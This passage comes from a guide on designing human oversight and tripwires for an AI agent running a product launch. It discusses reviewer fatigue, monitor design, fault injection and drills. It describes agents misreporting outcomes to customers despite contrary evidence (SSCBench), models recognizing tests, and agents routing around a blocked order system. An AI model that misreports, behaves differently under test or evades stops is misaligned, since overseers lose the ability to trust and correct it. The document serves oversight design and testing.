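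A careful user would approve most commands because most are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The later post describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

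The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the results to argue for making the automated check the default. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real," but points out that the check still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3 percent of its permission requests. This suggests that people review rare, large requests more carefully than frequent, small ones. But rejecting a plan may just be a convenient way to ask for changes, and Anthropic doesn't report whether users rejected the right plans.

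Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting the agent in about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

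Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That may be right, but interruptions could also rise without anyone paying closer attention, because users who turn off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Only 5 percent of interruptions were to change the requirements. These figures come from a language model's classification of coding sessions, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so they are weak evidence about how someone would review a twelve-week plan.

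The wholesaler should therefore keep tripwire reviews separate from routine permissions. If the overseer approves refunds all day by clicking a green button, a review of a failed assumption shouldn't use the same button.

### How many reviews one person can handle

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that asking a person to review more actions can make a system less safe. Turan labeled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and deliberately included many difficult cases. Three language models acting as reviewers labeled the same actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Turan had instructed them to have these attitudes, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions.

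Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. This reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, after which the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. At review number n, the chance is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

In the simulation, a program decides which actions to escalate to the reviewer, and the rest go ahead automatically. Escalating too few lets dangerous actions through unseen, but escalating too many tires the reviewer. If C is 25, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five from the 65th review onward.

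| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The formula also has no term for rest, so the modeled reviewer never recovers overnight. The wholesaler therefore can't use the percentages to decide how many reviews to hold. The general argument is more convincing, and Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, although they performed poorly at the start too.

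The tripwires for one launch should fire only a few times, so reviewing them will rarely tire anybody. Reviews can pile up when one person oversees many agents. With twenty agents, ten tripwires per agent, and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm per tripwire per week, the overseer would get four false alarms a week on average. If a proper review takes several days, that overseer will have to start skimming. Before adding an agent, the wholesaler should count the expected reviews across all agents, and give some agents to another overseer if there are too many reviews for one person.

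### What the reviewer should see first

Buçinca and colleagues tested several "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. They recruited 199 people online and showed them photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavor. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of which were wrong.

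One group worked without the AI. Two groups saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these was also told when the AI was unsure. The other three groups each had a different form of cognitive forcing. One had to click a button to see the suggestion, one had to wait 30 seconds for it, and one had to make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

The cognitive forcing groups relied significantly less on wrong suggestions than the groups that saw an explained suggestion immediately, but they still followed some when they would have done better alone. People rated the designs that helped most the worst, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy demanding mental work. The main result pools all three forms of forcing, so it doesn't show that choosing first works best. Choosing a food also takes far less time than reviewing a launch. But writing down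 an answer first takes an overseer perhaps ten minutes, so it is worth doing even on modest evidence.

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code relies on a similar idea. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results that tools return or the agent's explanations. Hiding the explanations keeps the agent from talking the model into a bad decision. Anthropic reports that when the model could see both the explanations and the tool results, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. It isn't known whether human reviewers would also do worse.

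In the launch, the first alert should therefore leave out the agent's message. It should show the overseer the demand entry from the frozen register, including the original reason for believing it, and the four weekly sales figures. It should also show the deadline for cancelling, how much money the wholesaler can still save, and which orders are on their way. The overseer then writes down how likely they think it is that demand has really failed, what they would do if they had to decide now, and what would change their mind. They read the agent's recommendation and hear from the sales manager only after writing this down.

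Holding back the agent's account has a drawback, because the agent knows the details of the plan best. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study felt lost when a summary had little connection to what the agent had done. The overseer can reduce this problem by asking the agent factual questions from the start, such as which advertisements ran in week 3, and asking for its opinion later. People can also become attached to their first answer, so the note should include what would change that answer.

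### Monday and Tuesday: finding out what happened

Suppose the wholesaler has set up the alert this way. On Monday, the overseer writes, "There is an 80 percent chance that demand is below 900. I would end the launch unless customers had trouble ordering."

The overseer first confirms the signal from a source other than the agent. The payment company received $204,000 over the four weeks, which at $60 a unit is 3,400 units, or 850 a week, so the sales report is correct. A fault could still have stopped customers from ordering, so the overseer also checks the log of daily test orders on the product page, which shows that all 28 went through.

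If the page had refused orders on four of those days, the overseer could have reached a very different conclusion, because 3,400 units in the remaining 24 days is 992 a week, almost exactly the forecast. A longer fault would have left too little data to judge demand at all. Finding a fault explains why the figures are low, but the overseer still needs some reason to believe that demand is healthy.

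On Tuesday, the overseer asks whether the assumption itself has failed, since four weeks of genuine sales can be low by bad luck. The earlier estimate gave a 91 percent chance of weak demand at an average of 850, but it depended on a guess about how often launches fail, so the overseer looks for other evidence. The sales manager blames the public holiday in week 2. Leaving that week out raises the average only to 857, so the holiday can't be the main cause. The overseer then finds that a competitor has sold a comparable product for $54 since week 1. Someone calls ten customers who put the product in their basket but didn't buy it, and six mention the competitor.

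Ten calls are a small sample, and people who abandon a basket aren't typical customers. But the calls, the competitor's price and the sales figures all point to weak demand. If they had conflicted, the overseer should have recorded "can't tell" and compared the options anyway, because the deadline is Friday.

### Wednesday: deciding what to do about it

The overseer now lists the steps that depended on the failed assumption. The weekly orders and the prices are in the register, but the overseer also has to look for commitments that the agent has already made based on the forecast. The wholesaler has 600 unsold units in the warehouse and another 2,000 arriving in weeks 5 and 6, so it has to sell 2,600 units whatever happens to the launch. An advertising campaign booked for week 8 is also based on sales of 1,000 a week, but nobody had thought to put it in the register.

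The person next asks whether the wholesaler would start this plan today, knowing what it knows now. It wouldn't, because at $60, with sales of 850, the launch loses $1,000 a week, and the competitor is unlikely to go away. The question is useful because it leaves out the money and effort already spent. But a "no" doesn't automatically mean the wholesaler should stop. A half-built bridge may still be worth finishing if the second half costs little, even if nobody would start building it today.

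The overseer compares continuing, revising and ending the plan, counting only future costs and income. This is a good time to read the agent's recommendation, because it is now one option among several.

| Option | If demand at $60 is about 850 | If demand at $60 is really 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Loses about $80,000 in fees and unsold stock | Earns about $16,000 by week 12 |
| Cut the price to $55 | Loses about $24,000 if sales rise to 1,000 | Loses money unless sales exceed 1,200 |
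| End the launch and sell the remaining stock | Loses about $3,000 | Gives up at most $16,000 |

The $16,000 is a profit of $2,000 a week for eight more weeks. The $24,000 is the $3,000 weekly loss calculated earlier for a price of $55, over eight weeks. Selling the remaining 2,600 units would take about three weeks and lose $1,000 a week, if the fixed costs end when the stock runs out.

The agent's message was accurate but incomplete. The only alternative the agent considered was continuing unchanged, which loses much more than the price cut if the cut works. An overseer who had read the message first could have checked every figure, found no mistake, and approved a plan that loses $21,000 more than ending the launch. The agent was trying to bring sales back to 1,000 units, and the price cut might well have achieved that.

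Ending is better than continuing unchanged if the chance of weak demand is above one in six, since 80,000 × 1/6 equals 16,000 × 5/6. The overseer put that chance at 80 percent on Monday, and Tuesday's evidence raised it. The comparison leaves out sales after week 12. If a healthy launch would bring in another $100,000 after that, the break-even chance rises from 17 to 59 percent, and ending is still better but by a much smaller margin.

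The overseer should also look for revisions the agent didn't propose. The wholesaler can cancel for free until Friday, so the supplier has a good reason to negotiate. At a unit cost of $38, the launch would break even at 818 units a week and might be worth keeping. The supplier offers $39, which raises the break-even point to 857, just above current sales. It also offers to move the cancellation date back by two weeks for $5,000. Two more weeks of sales data would help only if they showed demand was healthy after all. The chance of that is 9 percent and the gain would be at most $16,000, so the extra information is worth no more than $1,440. The overseer declines both offers.

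### When a second person is needed

Most reviews need only one person. If an invoice is for $42 because the supplier used last year's price list, the purchasing manager can get it corrected with a phone call, and a second reviewer would just cause delay. Sharing a decision can also make each person less careful, because each may rely on the other.

The wholesaler should require a second reviewer when the overseer has a personal stake in the plan, for example because they proposed it or promised results to a superior. It should also require one when the overseer wants to continue the plan unchanged, if that is allowed, and a wrong decision would be expensive. A review that requires specialist knowledge needs a specialist, such as the company lawyer for the cancellation clause.

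Another good reason is a change of mind after reading the agent's recommendation. Suppose the overseer wrote "end the launch" on Monday but wants to approve the price cut on Wednesday. The agent may have pointed out something important, or it may just have been persuasive. The overseer will have trouble telling which, and the note from Monday lets someone else see the change.

The second person should see the same material in the same order, and write down an answer before hearing the overseer's. Someone who is given the overseer's finished analysis is in much the same position as someone reading the agent's message. The wholesaler should also choose this person in week 0, because some managers tolerate far more risk than others, and an overseer who picks a colleague in week 5 can easily pick one who will agree. A subordinate is a poor choice because they are also likely to agree.

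A language model is a poor substitute here, because the paired models in Barkett and colleagues' experiment escalated. The overseer could still use one to check the arithmetic or produce arguments against their preferred option.

In the launch, the overseer had proposed the product to the sales director, so the finance manager does a second review on Thursday, looks at the sales figures, the payment record and the notes on the competitor, and independently writes "end." If the overseer and the finance manager had disagreed, they would have had one day to find out why. If they still hadn't agreed by Friday, the default that the overseer approved in week 0 would have applied, and the wholesaler would have sent notice to the supplier.

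### Recording the reason

The overseer writes down the reason for the decision before acting on it. Someone who wasn't involved should be able to see from the record what the reviewers knew, which options they compared and why they chose one. A note such as "reviewed, fine to proceed" would be useless because it would fit any decision and any evidence. The record should also keep the overseer's first answer from Monday, even if it turned out to be wrong, and the agent's recommendation, with the reason for rejecting it.

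For the launch, the person can explain most of the decision in three sentences: "Sales averaged 850 over four weeks, and payments and test orders rule out a fault. Cutting the price to $55 would lose about $3,000 a week even if sales recovered to 1,000. We are ending the launch because we expect sales at $60 to stay below 900."

The wholesaler can check the prediction in the last sentence. The remaining 2,600 units will stay on sale at $60, so sales figures will keep arriving for about three weeks after the overseer sends notice on Friday. If those figures average 1,000, the reviewers were probably wrong about demand and should find out how before the next launch.

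## Testing tripwires before and during use

In the launch, every step from the sales figures to the overseer's review worked the first time anyone needed it. Any of them could have failed while the others worked, so the wholesaler should test each one separately.

| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signal track the assumption? | Compare old signals with what turned out to be true | A stock fault makes healthy demand look weak |
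| Does the threshold fire when it should? | Replay the rule on past records | The average still includes two good weeks |
| Does the agent stop? | Inject failures into a copy of the system, then hold drills on the live one | The agent emails its order to the supplier |
| Does the person re-examine the plan? | Hold drills and plant errors | The overseer clicks "approve" within a minute |

Suppose that when demand falls, the sales figures reflect it 95 percent of the time, the rule fires 84 percent of the time, the stop works 99 percent of the time, and the review reaches a sound decision 80 percent of the time. If these are independent, all four steps succeed 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.99 × 0.80, or 63 percent of the time. Making the stop perfect would add less than one percentage point, but improving the review to 90 percent would add about eight. A wholesaler that tested only the stop, because software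 is the easiest part to test, would think the tripwire worked almost every time.

### Replaying old records

In a replay, the wholesaler runs the rule on stored data from earlier launches, one week at a time. Suppose it has records of 20 launches and rescales each to a forecast of 1,000 units a week. The replay should use only the figures available at the time, because later corrections would make the rule look better than it was.

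Someone first has to decide which old launches had weak demand. Even a twelve-week average has a standard error of 29 units, so a launch that averaged 890 could belong in either group. A launch rescued by a price cut in week 3 should be left out, since nobody knows how it would have sold at the planned price. To test the signal, the wholesaler can check whether sales in the first four weeks predicted sales in the other eight, and find out what happened in the launches where they didn't.

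Replay also makes it easy to compare thresholds. Turan saved a risk score from 0 to 100 for each of the 125 agent actions in the study, then tried different limits without running the model again. The system sent 26 percent of the safe actions to a reviewer with a limit of 35, and 88 percent with a limit of 10. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send practically every safe one too. Turan warns that all the study's results come from the same 125 actions and so don't confirm one another independently.

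The wholesaler would make this mistake if it chose its limit by replay and then cited the same replay as evidence that the limit works. Suppose two of the 20 launches had a true mean of 850. In the replay, a limit of 900 catches both and gives one false alarm, while a limit of 875 catches both and gives none, so 875 looks perfect. But by the earlier arithmetic, a limit of 875 catches a fall to 850 only 69 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for 900. It would catch both launches 48 percent of the time, so the perfect score could easily be luck.

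The usual remedy, choosing the limit on some of the records and testing it once on the rest, works poorly here. If one launch in ten has weak demand, six held-back launches have only a 47 percent chance of including a weak one. The wholesaler should keep the limit from the cost calculation and use the replay to look for large errors, such as three times as many false alarms as expected. A computer can also simulate thousands of weak launches, but simulated sales follow whatever bell curve the programmer assumed. If the replay reveals a serious problem, the wholesaler should change the limit before freezing the register.

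### Injecting failures into a copy

The old records can't show whether the agent stops, because it wasn't running those launches. The wholesaler can test this with fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose and watching what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them in live use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice of injecting failures into working internet services to Netflix's "Simian Army" and applies fault injection to AI agents.

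*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects three kinds of fault into an agent's tool calls: wrong content, bad timing and replies in the wrong format. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, add slow or unavailable services and contradictory results from different tools. They recommend starting in an isolated test environment and making it more realistic as confidence grows.

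For the launch, the wholesaler needs copies of the sales system, the order system, the monitor and the agent, with a dummy mailbox in place of the supplier's. The tester enters sales of 870, 830, 880 and 820 and checks that the permit ends, that the order system refuses the next order, and that the agent doesn't email the order instead. In other runs, the tester should leave out the sales report, put a new date on last week's report, or crash the monitor. Some runs should use healthy sales figures, because a monitor that blocks every order would pass all the other tests.

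A test of this kind also has to record when each piece of information arrived, to show whether the agent already had evidence against a false statement when it made it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents retail and airline tasks with injected errors. In one example, an agent tries to change a flight booking, and the tool reports success although the booking hasn't changed. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and checks the booking only afterwards. In another, it sees the unchanged booking first and still tells the customer that the flight has been changed.

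In 44 of the 1,191 runs with injected errors, the agent relied on the error, and evidence against it appeared at some point. In only 17 of those runs, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact. Counting all 44 as cases of ignoring available evidence would overstate the number of such cases by a factor of 2.6.

A tester could make the same mistake in the launch by counting an order as a failure of the stop when the agent sent it five seconds before the bad sales figure reached the monitor. The test log should therefore record exactly when the figure arrived, when the permit ended and when the agent sent each order. The error also needs to be one the monitor can find. He, Dong and colleagues used only errors that an agent, using its normal tools, could discover before relying on them. If the tester falsifies both the sales report and the payment record so that they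 agree, there is no discrepancy to detect, and the run doesn't test how the monitor compares sources.

### Drills on the live system

A copy can differ from the real system in ways that matter. For example, someone may have given the live agent a second login months ago and forgotten to copy it. A drill tests the live chain by harmlessly imitating a failed assumption.

A drill for the launch could take place on Tuesday of week 2, when Monday's order has already gone out.

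1. A colleague from outside the project writes down the time and content of the drill and gives the note to the finance manager.
2. The colleague sends the monitor a false invoice for $42 a unit, which the accounts department never receives.
3. The monitor should withdraw the permit and alert the overseer.
4. The colleague asks the agent for a small extra order, which the order system should refuse.
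5. The overseer starts a review as if the invoice were real.
6. The colleague ends the drill before anyone contacts the supplier, and the overseer restores the permit in time for next Monday's order.

Drills could teach the overseer to dismiss real alarms as drills. Everyone should therefore treat an alert as real until the colleague running the drill ends it. If a real tripwire fires during a drill, the drill should end at once.

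### How many drills are enough

If a tripwire has a true miss rate of m, the chance that it passes n independent drills without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a clean series leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the m for which this chance is 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Drills without a miss | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
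| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A tripwire that misses one failure in seven would still get through 20 drills without a miss about 5 percent of the time. When there are more than about 20 drills and no misses, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of drills.

With one miss in 20 drills, the true miss rate could be as high as 22 percent, and showing that it is 5 percent or less would take 93 drills with no more than one miss. A good tripwire can fail the stricter 59-drill test, because one with a true miss rate of 1 percent has a 45 percent chance of at least one miss in 59 drills. If the wholesaler repairs something after a miss, it should start counting again, since it now has a different system. If it changes nothing and carries on until it gets 59 passes in a row, it is taking repeated looks at the data, as in the clinical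 trials that McPherson criticized.

The formula also assumes the drills are independent. Sending the same false invoice to the same program 59 times is practically one drill. The wholesaler should vary the type of failure, its size and the time of day. It should also avoid dividing the drills among too many entries. With five entries, each gets about 12 of the 59 drills, and 12 clean drills still leave a possible miss rate of 22 percent for that entry.

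Software can run hundreds of tests on the copy overnight, but a live drill may take half a day of the overseer's time. One launch can probably accommodate at most three live drills. At that rate, a wholesaler that runs 20 launches a year on the same software would complete 60 drills, though one careless overseer among several good ones might not show up in the combined figure.

### Planted errors for reviewers

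Airports have tested reviewers with planted errors on a large scale. Baggage screeners look for weapons that hardly ever appear, and people are worse at spotting rare things. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. The projected images also give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

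*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88 percent of the planted items. Earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 percent. Under European Union rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

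The 88 percent is probably higher than the rate for real weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34 percent unrealistic. The share was 65 percent for items projected among loose objects in a tray and 8 percent for items inside bags. A gun lying on top of a small purse, for example, is easy to find, and no terrorist would put it there. But screeners who find more planted items also do better on certification tests, so the rates are still useful for comparing screeners.

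The American experience was less encouraging. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its screeners. Besides planted images, the TSA uses covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that when outside contractors repeated the local staff's covert tests at 40 airports, the screeners did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. The gap narrowed during the next six months, after headquarters discussed the results with the airports.

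GAO also found that up to 14 percent of airports had submitted no planted-image results for a whole year, partly because the TSA had switched the planted images off on some new machines for a long time due to a software problem. An empty record can therefore mean that nobody ran the test. The TSA issued new procedures for submitting the data in October 2016. A 2019 follow-up, also called *Aviation Security*, concluded that covert testing had improved but that the TSA needed to do more tests based on risk and to fix the weaknesses they exposed.

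Reid and colleagues recommend using planted errors to test people who approve AI agents' work. An organization can insert invented failures, known bad outputs, or past near misses into the normal stream of approvals. For a past case, someone with plenty of time first works out the right answer, and the organization then compares it with reviewers' decisions under their usual workload.

They also list measures of how busy reviewers are: how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they escalate or overrule, and what share of planted errors they catch. If the load passes a limit set in advance, the organization should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In another of their tests, reviewers use the records to reconstruct a completed piece of work, including why things happened and where someone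 could have intervened. These are recommendations rather than measured results, but the airport figures are a reason to think that planting errors, at least, is practical.

A single launch produces too few reviews to plant errors in regularly, and an error planted in a real review could cause a wrong decision by Friday. The wholesaler can test reviewers on past alerts instead. Before week 1, the overseer, the deputy and the finance manager each review three. In one, the payment total covers five weeks instead of four, which makes weak sales look healthy. Another contains no error, so a reviewer who objects to everything doesn't get a perfect score. The results will be rough, because even with ten planted errors, a reviewer who catches seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from 35 to 93 percent.

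### When people or agents recognize the test

Hospitals have measured how much people's behavior changes when they know someone is checking. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation of hand washing at a hospital in Taiwan. In 3,047 matched pairs of observations, staff cleaned their hands on 78 percent of the occasions when they should have under open observation, and on 55 percent under secret observation.

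The size of the difference also varied between groups. Nurses did better than physicians under open observation (84 percent against 68) but slightly worse under secret observation (54 percent against 57), so a manager who relied on the open checks would have retrained the wrong group.

The improvement may also end when the check does. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, used dispensers that recorded every use in one German intensive care unit. Hand cleaning increased during announced observations and returned to its previous level immediately afterwards. The observer recorded 70 percent adherence, and the researchers estimated the normal rate at 53 percent. That estimate is uncertain, because their average dispenser counts, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with an observer and 2.6 without, would put it closer to 47 percent.

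An overseer who knows a drill is coming on Tuesday will probably read Tuesday's alert more carefully than usual. The wholesaler should keep the date secret, use realistic figures and hold some drills at inconvenient times, such as Sunday evening. Someone outside the team should run the drills, because the overseer's assistant could easily give the date away.

AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use to some extent. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. A simple measure of each model's internal activity separated test prompts from real users' messages with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test. The test prompts came from a benchmark and the users'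 messages from real chats, so the measure may partly have detected a difference in style. Still, if an agent doesn't mention being tested during a drill, that is poor evidence that it mistook the drill for real use.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 percent, and work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. In the launch, the order system rejects an order without a permit whether or not the agent suspects a drill. But that suspicion could affect whether the agent then looks for another way to place the order, so the copy should use the real supplier's name and realistic messages rather than "Test Supplier 1."

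### A test schedule for the launch

| When | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the start | Replay the demand and margin rules on the 20 old launches | About as many false alarms as calculated |
| Two weeks before | 59 varied failures in the copy for each of the five entries, plus 100 healthy runs | No order gets through after the permit ends, and no healthy run stops |
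| One week before | Three old cases for each reviewer, some with planted errors | Reviewers find the errors and write down an answer before reading the agent's advice |
| Sunday evening before week 1 | Drill in which the overseer has agreed not to answer | The deputy gets the alert at noon on Monday and starts a review |
| Every Monday | A false bad report to the copy of the monitor | The copy withdraws its permit |
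| Week 2 | Live drill with the false invoice | The order system refuses the extra order, and the overseer starts a review that day |
| Weeks 4 and 5 | No live drills | |
| Week 7 or 8 | Live drill on a different entry | As in week 2 |
| After any change to the agent's model, the monitor or the order system | Repeat the failures in the copy | As before the start |
| Week 12 | Check whether each assumption held | The log contains every miss |

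The wholesaler holds no live drills in weeks 4 and 5 because that is when a real demand alarm is most likely to matter and the overseer may need every day for the review. In the running example, the wholesaler ended the launch in week 5, so the later drills wouldn't have happened.

A miss in the copy should delay the launch until someone has found the cause. A poor result on the old cases is harder to fix in a week, so the wholesaler could have a second person join every review in this launch or choose another overseer.

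### What to log

Each time a tripwire fires, the log should include the time, the figure that triggered it, and how long remained until the plan's next deadline. After the review, someone attaches the overseer's notes and adds how many hours the review took and whether the plan changed. The entry has to stay editable because false alarms and misses often become clear only later. Drills belong in the same log but need a label so that they aren't counted as real firings.

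The log should also record every check that found nothing wrong. Otherwise, reviewers can't tell a tripwire that never fired from one that somebody switched off.

After each launch, someone who didn't run it should check whether each assumption in the register held. Without this check, misses can go unnoticed, so a log that lists none doesn't show that none occurred.

### Reading a year's log

Suppose the wholesaler runs 20 launches the following year with similar registers. It has added an entry for returns, which assumes that customers send back at most 8 percent of units within the 30-day return window. The demand and margin entries share a row because low sales usually trigger both. The log excludes drills.

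| Entry | Firings | False alarms | Misses found later | Typical review time | Plan changed | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and margin | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 days | 5 | 1 |
| Delivery | 14 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes | 0 | 14 |
| Unit cost | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Returns | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 days | 1 | 3 |

The demand and margin tripwires seem to work. They led to five changes in the plan, and the only override followed a false alarm. They missed one launch in which demand fell in week 3, a drop that the four-week average was always likely to catch too late. The changes may not have improved the plan, so the wholesaler should also check whether the predictions in the review notes came true.

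The cancellation tripwire never fired, but the company lawyer read all 20 files at the end of the year and found two contracts whose cancellation period had been shortened. In both cases, the supplier had sent the new terms as an attachment, which the monitor didn't open. The tripwire had passed every drill because the testers always put the false terms in the body of the message. The monitor needs to read attachments, and the drills need to include them.

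Overseers overrode the delivery tripwire all 14 times, after reviews of about 20 minutes. They may have stopped taking it seriously, or a delivery on day 15 may not matter, in which case the assumption wasn't load-bearing as written. To find out, the wholesaler checks what happened after each override. Eleven of the late orders arrived within two days and caused no trouble, but in the other three cases the warehouse ran out of stock, so both explanations are partly right. In the next register, a late order could trigger a quick check of the remaining stock, with a stop only if the stock would run out before the order arrived.

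The returns tripwire fired correctly four times, but never before week 6. Customers have 30 days to send a product back, so the figure isn't complete until after the deadline for giving notice. All four firings therefore also count as misses, and in three of these launches the overseer carried on because cancelling had become too expensive. A stricter limit wouldn't help, since the data would still arrive too late. The wholesaler could instead count the units returned within 14 days, if early returns in the old records predict the final rate, or negotiate a later cancellation date.

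## Whether people act on limits they set in advance

In the wholesaler's log, the demand and margin tripwires fired six times in a year, and the overseers changed the plan five times. It is unclear from the log whether the tripwires made the difference, because some overseers might have changed the plan after four bad weeks anyway. Finding out requires comparing people who set a limit in advance with similar people who didn't. Researchers have made such comparisons, often with students and in short tasks, and the results depend a lot on what happens when a figure reaches the limit.

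### Automatic sales and reminders

The stock market's version of a tripwire is the stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a chosen level. It is useful because many investors show the disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have gained value more readily than shares that have lost it. Keeping a losing share differs slightly from escalation because the investor need not put in new money, but in both cases the person puts off accepting a loss.

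Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, gave 72 people at the University of Konstanz 2,000 points each to trade six invented assets over about 30 rounds. In every round, each price either rose by 6 percent or fell by 5 percent. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40 and 60 percent, but participants didn't know which asset had which chance. An asset that had lost value was more likely to have a low chance of rising, so the sensible policy was to sell losers and keep winners.

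One group bought and sold by hand. A second group also had to set a lower and an upper price when they bought an asset, and the computer sold it when the price reached either one. Anyone who didn't want a limit could enter prices that the asset would never reach. A third group set a lower and an upper price as a plan, but the computer only notified them when the asset reached one, and they decided whether to sell.

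| Group | Chances to sell a loser that people took | Chances to sell a winner that people took |
|---|---|---|
| Trading by hand | 5.9% | 14.1% |
| Automatic sale at the limit | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| Reminder at the limit | 5.0% | 13.8% |

With automatic sales, people sold losers about four times as often. The reminder made no visible difference, although 20 of the 22 people analyzed in that group had set at least one limit. This suggests that emotion in the moment is not the only reason people hold on to losers, because a reminder of the plan they made when calmer should then have helped.

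People could move their limits in any round, and after an automatic sale they could buy the asset back at once for the same price, but they generally didn't. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that people benefit from committing to a loss before it happens. Another possible explanation is that people tend to stick with the default. Someone who does nothing no longer owns the asset after an automatic sale, but still owns it after a reminder. Under either explanation, the wholesaler should prefer a tripwire that withdraws the agent's permissions to one that emails the overseer.

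The experiment has some weaknesses. The reminder group took part in a separate session, so it may have differed from the others in some way besides the reminder. Seven of the 22 people analyzed in the automatic group set no limit. The people with automatic sales didn't earn significantly more. Their median was 2,584 points, compared with 2,562 for all participants. Fischbacher and colleagues expect a longer game would have produced a difference, but they didn't run one.

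Evidence from real markets is mixed and harder to interpret. Fischbacher and colleagues cite research by Richards and colleagues in which British investors who used stop-loss orders had a smaller disposition effect. They also cite Linnainmaa's finding that Finnish investors who used orders that sell automatically at a gain had a larger effect. Investors choose whether to use these orders, so more disciplined investors may be more likely to place a stop-loss.

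A tripwire is only partly like a stop-loss order, because it stops the agent automatically but a person still has to decide whether to end the launch. The closest match to a stop-loss order in the launch is the default the overseer approved in week 0, under which the wholesaler gives the supplier notice if nobody has decided by Friday of week 5.

### Planning to switch and planning to think

The review after a stop can end in any decision, so the overseer has committed only to reconsidering the plan. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) compared that kind of commitment with a commitment to change course. An implementation intention is a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y."

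In the first study, 183 people at the University of Hamburg took what they believed was a test of general knowledge. Each chose one of three strategies, which differed in how many questions appeared on the screen at a time, and explained the choice in writing. Having to justify a choice tends to make people stick to it. Before the test, one group told themselves that they would work only with the best strategy. Two more groups did the same and also planned how to respond to disappointing feedback. One planned to switch strategies, and the other planned to think about how things had been going. A control group set neither the goal nor a plan.

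After another ten screens, everyone received invented feedback that the first half of the test had gone rather poorly. Half of the participants had scored on nine of those ten screens and the other half on only one, so their recent results were either rising or falling when they had to decide whether to switch. The table gives the share of people who changed strategy.

| What people told themselves beforehand | Recent results getting worse | Recent results improving |
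|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| "Use the best strategy" | 39% | 36% |
| The same, plus a plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| The same, plus a plan to think | 70% | 35% |

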